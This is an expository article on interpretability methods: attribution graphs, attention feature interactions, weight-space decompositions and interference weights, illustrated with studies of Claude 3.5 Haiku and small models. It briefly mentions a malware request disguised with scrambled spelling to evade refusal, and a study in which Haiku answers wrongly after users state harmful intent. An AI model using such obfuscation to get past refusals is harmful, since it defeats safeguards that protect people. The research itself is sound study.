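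A feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature receives 1.5 from one feature, 0.8 from another and −0.2 from an error, its input is 2.1. If its threshold is 1, the feature is active with strength 2.1. The resulting *attribution graph* has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens.

An error node represents what the transcoder missed at one layer and token. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends there. In one case, Claude refused a disguised request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not determine what had activated the refusal features. For another prompt, paths that led back to the input carried 61% of the influence on the output with a cross-layer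 transcoder and 37% with single-layer transcoders.

### Pruning and checking the graph

To prune a graph, the team ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, if a feature supplies 60% of another's input, and that one supplies half of the output's, the path between them counts for 0.3. The team keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. These are the results for one prompt, where the model had to complete an acronym:

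| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes that are still in the graph and are not errors.

Researchers then group similar features into *supernodes* by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the team treated the three features as one node.

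An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its edges are only hypotheses about the original. To test them, the researchers suppress or amplify a supernode in the original model and see whether other features and the output change as predicted. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for individual short connections than for long chains of them.

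Some of the tests in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) can hardly fail. When the researchers change a feature across a range of layers, they block the change's knock-on effects within that range, so features there are bound to respond as the graph predicts. They also usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

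### The state containing Dallas

Lindsey's team used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first, or it could have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". A shortcut also goes more directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses the route through Texas and the shortcut at once.

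When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

For a more demanding test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the shortcut, swapping these features should have made little difference. Templeton and colleagues had no evidence of this kind for their Lakers and California features.

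In another case, Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The output alone would not suggest this. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for "green" at the line break, the last word changed, but the same replacement at other tokens had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

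In arithmetic, the edges can explain why particular features exist. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Haiku that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Between the inputs and the answer are features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The model needs this intermediate step because a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Its input adds a separate contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, so a feature that responds to every sum of 5 would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

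When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even in those cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, chosen because the team learned something interesting. These examples show that Haiku can reason in two steps or plan a rhyme, but not how often it does so.

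### Explaining where a head attends

Freezing the attention patterns leaves a serious gap in the graph. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally". It doesn't show how the model picked out that earlier word, which is the interesting part of induction. Elhage and colleagues had explained this for small models in 2021 by examining the weights.

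Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. If the streams at tokens i and j are both sums of features, the attention score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ becomes a sum over pairs of features:

Σₚ Σᵣ fₚ(xᵢ) fᵣ(xⱼ) × (dₚᵀ W_QK dᵣ) + terms for constants and errors

Each term pairs a *query feature* at the attending token with a *key feature* at a token it may attend to. If the two features have strengths 2 and 3 and the last factor is 0.4, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the score.

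The team also needed to know which heads carried each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, they put autoencoder features on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. But this meant giving up the transcoders, so connections through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

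In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that matter have high scores for names in general and higher scores for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of about 3 to 10% of the heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. The researchers had to change so many heads partly because other heads compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

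The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a feature for yellow with one for red on the query side of these heads changed "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

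A list of feature pairs explains a head's scores but not its final attention weights, because tokens compete in the softmax. Researchers still have to look by hand for what kept a head from attending elsewhere. The team also labelled heads by what they did on a single prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tool for examining how a head behaves across a wide range of text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys align to give high scores.

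### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* used these query and key interactions to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes gives wrong answers to people who say they mean harm. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but when a statement of harmful intent came before each question, it answered only 62 correctly (48.1%). Guessing would do about as well, while a model that always withheld the right answer would score zero.

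In about 93% of cases, a feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the correct one, so Haiku didn't seem to have lost the information about which answer was true. The attention heads that normally find the correct answer often attended to the wrong one, which didn't fit the idea that a late layer reversed the choice after the heads had made it.

The researchers traced the problem to one refusal feature, which is normally active when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the query side of the answer-finding heads, this feature interacts with key-side features for harmful content and lowers the attention score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs. The refusal feature had no significant interaction with the features for correct answers. It therefore seems to reduce the heads' attention to harmful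 text, so the correct answer can score lower than the wrong one.

Steering this one refusal feature negatively brought accuracy back to 93%. This could have worked for many reasons, but the researchers got the same result when they changed the feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads, which is much stronger evidence that it acts through attention.

This account is incomplete. If harmful content in the correct answer causes the problem, suppressing the harm-detection feature there should solve it, but this didn't work consistently. Amplifying the same feature on the wrong answer, however, raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that harm detection may involve many features across several layers, and they found that reconstruction errors also interact with the refusal feature. Anthropic asks readers to treat the study as preliminary.

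### A replication on GPT-2 small

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tested circuit tracing on a task that other researchers had already explained in terms of neurons. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model predicted the same token as the original 59% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues had reported 50% for their 18-layer model, but their sample left out easy tokens.

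The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should be completed with a year after 1711. In the earlier work, Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. The transcoder's most influential features also seemed to concern larger numbers, since they were active just before such numbers in ordinary text. One also responded to a date in Roman numerals.

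But some of these features promoted much the same years whatever the starting year was. One promoted 62 even when the war had begun in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and mainly promoted numbers between 10 and 30. The model could still combine many such features to compare years correctly, but that explanation would differ from the one based on neurons. Goodfire chose the features using the single year 1711 and picked the clearest examples by hand, so the study doesn't settle which explanation is closer to what GPT-2 does.

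Other researchers can now try the method without training their own transcoders. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced openly available cross-layer transcoders and a post about the method written jointly by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) studies Qwen-3 models using released transcoders with 163,840 features each.

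### What the graph takes on trust

An attribution graph explains the original model only if the replacement network gets its results in the same way. But the replacement is trained to match the outputs of the original's MLPs, and it can do that in a different way. Suppose that the original model has features A, B and C in three different layers, and that A activates B, which activates C. In a cross-layer transcoder, A can write the outputs of all three layers itself. This reconstructs the outputs just as well, and the sparsity penalty may be lower because only one feature is active instead of three. The graph would then show A acting directly on the output and omit B and C.

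Ameisen and colleagues saw something like this in the Copenhagen example. With single-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph was easier to read but showed none of this reinforcement. If the original model works that way, the graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

The graph also depends on the dictionary. To look for a feature that makes Haiku output "during", the team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word. No feature was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders had even narrower features. A supernode for outputting "during" would therefore contain different features for different prompts, which is one reason graphs for single prompts don't easily combine into a graph of the whole model.

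Labels are another source of error. In the arithmetic study, the researchers first labeled features based on ordinary text. They could then check what a feature did on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that their labels were often wrong. For instance, they had thought a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Few other subjects allow such a complete check.

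Finally, the graph shows only active features, though an inactive one can matter. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that the declining features are off and what turned them off. Ameisen and colleagues found the declining features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they had to suspect such features existed to know which prompts to compare.

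## Splitting the weights into components

Transcoders describe a replacement network, which may compute the original's outputs in a different way. Some researchers think the mistake lies in the choice of what to decompose, and that they should look for the parts of the weights themselves. Like Sharkey and colleagues, Goodfire argues that activations show only the inputs and outputs of a computation, while the weights carry it out. Circuits of heads and neurons do use the original weights, but they divide them along the architecture's boundaries, which a mechanism may cross.

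Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers. But if we write all the network's weights as one long vector, the fact corresponds to another vector of the same length, with zeros for the weights that have nothing to do with it. Subtracting that vector from the weights should change the output only on texts that use the fact. Braun and colleagues call such a vector a *parameter component*. They aim to find a set of components that add up to the network's weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

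Any subset of these components forms a set of weights that the same architecture could have. This isn't guaranteed for transcoders, because they are usually much wider than the layer they imitate and can compute functions that the layer can't.

### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

The January 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a fixed number of components, each with as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the k highest-scoring components, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's output. Other terms in the loss push the components to add up to the original weights and push each component to involve few directions in few layers.

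Braun and colleagues tried APD on three toy networks. In the toy model of superposition, with five features in two dimensions, it found one component per feature. In a network trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, it found one component per function, although each function used several neurons. It also worked when those neurons were spread over two layers.

APD was impractical for anything larger. Storing 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings, and nobody knows the right k for a real network in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with both problems. Their method, SPD, breaks each weight matrix into *subcomponents* of the form

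u vᵀ

Each subcomponent in SPD is a rank-one matrix formed from two vectors, u and v. Its output is u scaled by how far the input points along v. Instead of fixing the number of active components at k, SPD learns which subcomponents are needed for each input, and tests this by randomly weakening the others.

SPD gave cleaner results on the same toy networks and passed a test that APD failed. For this test, the team inserted a matrix into the superposition network that leaves its two-dimensional input unchanged. SPD described this matrix with two subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to it. A transcoder could describe the same step with more and more features, because narrower features lower its loss.

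The two methods disagreed on one point, the output matrix of the 50-neuron network. APD had split it into about 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found a single block that the network uses for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's answer came from a badly chosen k. But they hadn't been sure beforehand which result to expect, so this part of the toy network couldn't test either method against a known answer.

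### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Nobody had used SPD on a whole language model before Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, since the abbreviation APD was taken. It writes every weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Training keeps Δ small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. The triangle of three features in two dimensions is a small example. Its matrix has three columns, and each subcomponent reads one feature and writes that feature's arrow. When only feature 1 is present, the other two subcomponents multiply zero, so removing them doesn't change the hidden vector.

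In a real model, it is rarely so obvious which subcomponents an input needs. VPD trains a second network, the *causal importance function*, to predict this from the model's activations. For every subcomponent at every token, it outputs a number g between 0 and 1, where 0 means the model can do without the subcomponent there and 1 means the model needs it. Going by its published dimensions, this second network has about 400 million weights in its layers, while the model it helps to explain has 67 million parameters. Researchers can check its outputs by ablation, but they can't directly see how it computes them.

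To check the verdicts during training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a *mask*

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, so the subcomponent may disappear, stay, or lose part of its strength. If g is 0.3, the mask lies between 0.3 and 1. Δ always has an importance of 0. The model's output should stay about the same for every possible choice of the r's.

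There are infinitely many choices of r's, so VPD picks some at random and gets others from an optimiser, the *adversary*, which searches for the values that damage the output most. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance function to limit the damage in both cases. It also penalises high importance values, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as needed. When a decomposition was trained only on random masks, an adversary could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

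This is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once and checking the output. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of a word by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the weaker test would let us discard the pair. But removing just one changes the score, so both count as important under VPD.

### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

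Bushnaq and colleagues justify the strict requirement with a counterexample. In it, each text in the training data has its own component, which makes the network give the right output on that text and is labeled important only there. One more component, never labeled important, makes the components sum to the original weights. When all the unimportant components are removed, this decomposition reproduces every output perfectly, using one component per text. But it is only a lookup table, which someone could construct without examining how the network works.

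The lookup table fails, for example, on a network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and two training inputs. The table has a component of 2 for each input and a leftover component of −2, which add up to 2. On the first input, keeping only that input's component gives the right answer. The other two components are supposed to be unimportant, so removing either or both shouldn't change the output. But if we remove only the leftover, the weight becomes 4 and the output is twice what it should be. A single component of 2, important on both inputs, doesn't have this problem.

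The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second, a model with both sets should still behave correctly on both texts. In principle, researchers could build up from single texts to an account of the whole model. They can't count on this with circuits found by learning on-off switches. Bushnaq and colleagues think such circuits are very unlikely to survive an adversary, because the methods that find them test only the one combination that the switches specify.

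### Results on a small language model

The team trained a four-layer transformer and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 were still in use at the end, and that number barely depends on how many subcomponents the team allows. Processing a token takes an average of 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%. An LLM judge found the subcomponents about as coherent as transcoder features, once the team ignored importance values below 0.1.

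The next table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on different selections of components. The last column shows what share of its original training the unmodified model had completed when it did equally well.

| What the model runs on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
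| Only the important subcomponents | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

The loss of 2.72 shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the right weights, but not that a few of them are enough for any given token. The last row tests this shorter description by keeping only subcomponents above an importance threshold, and the loss depends on that threshold. At best, the typical probability of the right token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. This is a sizeable drop, but it comes from replacing every decomposed matrix in the model, whereas the GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million entries reduced performance about as much at a single layer. The team could have made this score almost perfect by training for it directly, but a lookup table would also score perfectly.

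VPD's advantage over transcoders disappeared when both were trained to preserve the output of the whole model. In the first comparison, the transcoders had been trained to imitate each layer's output, and VPD damaged the model's predictions less for a given number of active units. With the same training goal, the best transcoders did better than VPD, provided that the test matched their training.

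That condition matters a great deal because, when transcoders replace all the MLPs at once, errors from the early layers reach the later ones. One can train and test each transcoder either on its layer's normal inputs or on inputs that contain these errors. The numbers below are increases in loss.

| | Tested on normal inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on normal inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
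| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that faithfully copied its layer would do about equally well in both columns. These transcoders evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original layers don't do. This is better evidence for VPD than its original lead, because it concerns whether the pieces compute the same thing as the original layers.

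The adversary is a harder test, and VPD only partly passes it. When the adversary has 20 steps to search for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83. It rises to 3.8 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence below 11, so the adversary can make the model confidently wrong by removing only subcomponents that supposedly don't matter.

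Requiring perfect resistance would be too strict, though. Suppose that a layer contains 100 inactive circuits, and that half of them add 0.01 to some score and half subtract 0.01, so that together they have no effect. An adversary that removes all the negative ones raises the score by 0.5, even though the model wasn't using any of them. To make such attacks harder, Bushnaq and colleagues have the adversary use the same masks on many texts at once, so that it has to find systematic faults. They don't know how much resistance is enough for explanations of single texts to combine reliably, or whether their decomposition has it. They suggest asking which ablations a researcher would realistically want to perform.

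### One behaviour across several heads

VPD treats attention matrices like any other weight matrices, and a subcomponent can span all the heads in a layer. In the model's second layer, one head gives around 60% of its attention to the previous token. Someone analyzing the layer head by head would label it a previous-token head, but several other heads in the layer also attend strongly to that token.

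To see whether these heads share a mechanism, the team wrote the attention scores as a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. In head h, the pair q and k adds this to the score that token i gives to token j:

(v_q · xᵢ) × (u_qʰ · R_τ u_kʰ) × (v_k · xⱼ)

The read vectors v are the same for every head. Each u has a separate part for each head, so one pair can act in several heads with different strengths. R_τ is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the two tokens, which is how this model represents word order.

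The rotation lets a pair favour recent tokens, whatever the words are. Suppose the middle factor is cos(30° × (τ − 1)). It is 1 for the previous token, 0.87 at a distance of two, 0.5 at three and 0 at four.

Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 behave much like this. They are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

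The removal doesn't isolate the pair's effect, because the same query subcomponent also works with other key subcomponents. With key subcomponent 119, for example, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. But the team also subtracted only that pair's term from the attention scores, and attention to the recent past collapsed across the same heads. This is good evidence that the heads share this mechanism.

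The heads may still matter for what the model copies, because they seem to read from different parts of the residual stream. This would let the layer carry forward more information than one head could, though the measured differences are slight. A graph of heads would therefore split one attention pattern into several nodes, while a graph of only query and key subcomponents would omit the differences in what each head copies.

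Other attention subcomponents are more selective. Query subcomponent 308 is active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". It matters only if it can match a key subcomponent for one of those words. The match is crude, and the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The previous-token pair was a favourable case because few mechanisms in the layer are always on. According to a comment under the team's forum post, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used them all at every token. The method finds parts by detecting when the model doesn't need them, so it treats parts that are always used together as one part.

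The team also used subcomponents as nodes in attribution graphs and edited one by hand to change the model's emoticons. They did all of this on a model far smaller than any in commercial use.

### Decomposing only what some inputs use

A full decomposition takes a lot of computing power. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation by looking only for the parts that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs. On those inputs, the subcomponents have to reproduce the network's output while an adversary weakens Δ. On ordinary text, Δ stays switched on and does whatever the subcomponents don't.

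They used this method to extract the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model with only those subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but failed on every other language they tried.

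In a 12-layer model, they found subcomponents that make it complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", two very common lines of Python. They then swapped the write vectors of the numpy and pandas subcomponents at two places in the model. The edited model completed each line with the other abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not rewarded subcomponents for working after such a swap, so this result is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction score. But these are short memorised phrases, which are about the easiest case. The method may also miss a mechanism if the model has a second one that does the same job, because either alone can reproduce the output.

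### Tying weights to features

A VPD subcomponent has a read vector and a write vector, but nothing connects them to features that someone has already identified. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tried to connect weight components to features with ASPD, a method that learns a dictionary of features and a set of weight components together, with one component for each feature.

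An encoder looks at the residual stream near a weight matrix and picks out a few active features, as in a sparse autoencoder. Feature number c also acts as the switch for component number c. If x is the input to the matrix, the method approximates the matrix's output as

ŷ = sum of (v_c · x) u_c over the active features c

Training optimizes the features to reconstruct the residual stream and, at the same time, the components to reconstruct the matrix's output. For most matrices, the features come from the stream before the matrix, so they show what a component reads. For an attention layer's output matrix, they come from the stream after the matrix, so they show what a component writes.

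VPD evaluates its subcomponents mainly by the model's final output, so the training signal must pass back through all the later layers. ASPD gets its signal at the matrix itself, which makes larger models easier to handle. Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and compared it with VPD and a transcoder. In one test, they gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. In another, they chose a feature from a separate autoencoder, removed the components that affected it most, and measured how specifically this changed the feature, compared with removing random components.

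| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Odd one out (chance 0.2)** | | | |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| **Specificity of edits (random removal 1)** | | | |
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD did badly here, and on the two larger models its components were no more coherent than chance. Its developers might have tuned it better, but the result suggests that it doesn't carry over easily to larger models. The local training signal explains only a little of the difference, since adding it to VPD raised the odd-one-out scores by 0.02 to 0.06. The edits are also imprecise in absolute terms. On Qwen-3-8B, the change in the chosen feature was only 0.053 times the change in the others.

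Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, into 442,368 components. They measured the connection between two components by multiplying the overlap between one's write vector and the other's read vector, in effect a virtual weight, by a measure of how strongly the two act on the same text. This gave a more detailed version of the indirect object circuit, in which a component for repeated names in a duplicate-token head and another in an induction head both feed an S-inhibition head. Removing one query component and one key component from the S-inhibition head's weights greatly weakened its characteristic attention pattern. The components can still be too broad. One responds to any token after a name, but the circuit requires a response specifically to the token after "John".

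ASPD gains its scale by dropping VPD's two distinctive conditions, that the components add up to the original weights and that inactive ones be harmless when switched back on. In the one-weight network, it could use a component of 2 for each input and rebuild every output perfectly. It has too few components to be a complete lookup table for billions of tokens, but its loss doesn't rule out the same fault on a smaller scale. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's conditions and left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. But their scores measure coherence and editing, so they can't show how much faithfulness is lost without the conditions. The paper also shows that a transcoder is a special case of its formula, which suggests that ASPD, though it links features to weight components, is closer to the feature tradition than its name implies.

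### How simple is a component?

VPD needs some measure of simplicity, because otherwise the whole network would count as one component and there would be nothing left to explain. It uses rank, but rank can miss complexity. Suppose that two unrelated circuits read along different vectors a and b but write along the same vector u. Then

u aᵀ + u bᵀ = u (a + b)ᵀ

so the two together still have rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

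They therefore added a penalty proportional to n log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. This grows slightly faster than n, which favors splitting a subcomponent into smaller ones. A subcomponent that matters on 64 tokens has a penalty of about 385, while two that each matter on 32 have a combined penalty of about 323. The team chose this formula largely because it worked, and doesn't claim it is the best.

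Neither measure accounts for what happens at the nonlinear functions. One subcomponent may write to a single MLP neuron and another to all 3,072 in its layer. Both have rank one, and if the model needs them equally often, VPD treats them as equally simple. Yet the second may be much harder to understand, because its effect depends on what every other subcomponent writes to those neurons. As Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, a short list of the weights a model uses is not the same as a short description of what it computes with them, and nobody has a general way to measure the length of such a description.

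The same problem arises when researchers group subcomponents into larger components. The team's grouping method balances the number of groups against their complexity, using a setting that the team did not tune carefully. It also groups subcomponents based only on whether they matter on the same token. In an induction head, the query subcomponents matter at the current token and the key subcomponents at an earlier one, so the method may never group them together.

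## Whether known features yield a readable graph

Even a perfect dictionary of features doesn't guarantee a readable graph. Researchers who start from features expect one because, once they know what each feature reads and writes, they can multiply to get every virtual weight, and they expect connections between meaningful nodes to be meaningful. But features that share dimensions also share the weights that pass through those dimensions, so the multiplication connects nearly every pair of features, whether or not the connection does anything useful.

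### Accidental edges in the triangle

The toy model of superposition with three features in two dimensions is enough to show the problem. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of model to study how a network stores features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat it instead as a very simple circuit that should copy each input feature to the matching output. The virtual weights from inputs to outputs are then the entries of WᵀW:

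| | To output 1 | To output 2 | To output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From input 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From input 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Copying needs only the three weights on the diagonal. Someone who read the whole table as a graph would find nine edges and correctly conclude that each feature suppresses the other two, but this suppression does nothing for the task.

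When only feature 1 is present, the edge from input 1 to output 2 has no effect, because the ReLU sets output 2 to zero with or without it. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the edge wrongly reduces output 2 from 1 to 0.5. If each feature is present 5% of the time, always at full strength, deleting this edge would lower the expected squared error by about 0.0007. Deleting the edge from input 2 to output 2 would raise the error by about 0.049, about 70 times as much.

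The network can't delete only the harmful edge, because each entry in the table is the dot product of two arrows, and three arrows in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another.

### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues call such edges *interference weights* and offer two definitions. In the first, interference is the difference between the network's virtual weights and the ideal weights it would learn if every feature had its own dimension. In the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss.

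The definitions give the same result for the −0.5s in the triangle, but they can differ elsewhere. If superposition shrinks a useful weight from 1 to 0.8, the weight contains −0.2 of interference by the ideal-weight definition. By the removal definition, the whole weight is real, because the network does worse without it.

To compare real weights with interference weights, the researchers trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2% of the time. They then trained it again from a different random start and plotted each virtual weight in one model against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more orderly but still differed between the models.

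Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar plot when they compared two one-layer language models, which is one reason to suspect that real models have interference weights too. But real and accidental weights overlapped in size in those models, so a researcher couldn't just ignore the small ones. The team reproduced this overlap with a network that imitates a sparse random circuit, using 128 features in 16 dimensions. They had to choose the settings with some care, and they found none where the resemblance survived full training. They call the whole study very preliminary.

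Olah and colleagues also explain why the ideal weights may be hard to recover mathematically. Suppose a network must double two features and stores them in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if the compressed network's weights were the sum of the weights for each job, this weight would be 4. Compressed sensing needs that kind of linear relationship, so it may not work here. Parameter decomposition also assumes that weights add up, but it could treat the shared 2 as one component. They find that less natural when two jobs share their weights only partly.

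Even if researchers could identify interference perfectly, they would still have to decide whether to discard it. These weights do affect the network, and some researchers suspect that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. A graph without them would be shorter but might not describe the network's behavior on those inputs. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference, but they aren't fully convinced.

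### A transformer with 331 million connections

The 2025 study used networks whose correct circuit the researchers had chosen themselves. In August 2026, an Anthropic team looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has 2.9 million parameters, which expand to about 331 million virtual weights, as mentioned earlier. The team replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term, and multiplied out every connection:

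| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions directly to output tokens | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions to output tokens through attention | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions directly to features | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions to features through attention | 84 million |
| Features to output tokens | 17 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, in attention scores | 105 million |

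A third of these weights connect tokens and positions to output tokens without involving any learned feature. Tokens and positions are known in advance, so if these connections make no sense, a poor dictionary can't be the reason.

In one of the team's examples, the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The other contributions look odd too, since the attention layer gives its highest score to "ely", in lower case, and the MLP gives its highest to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the one token to which every path gives a fairly high score.

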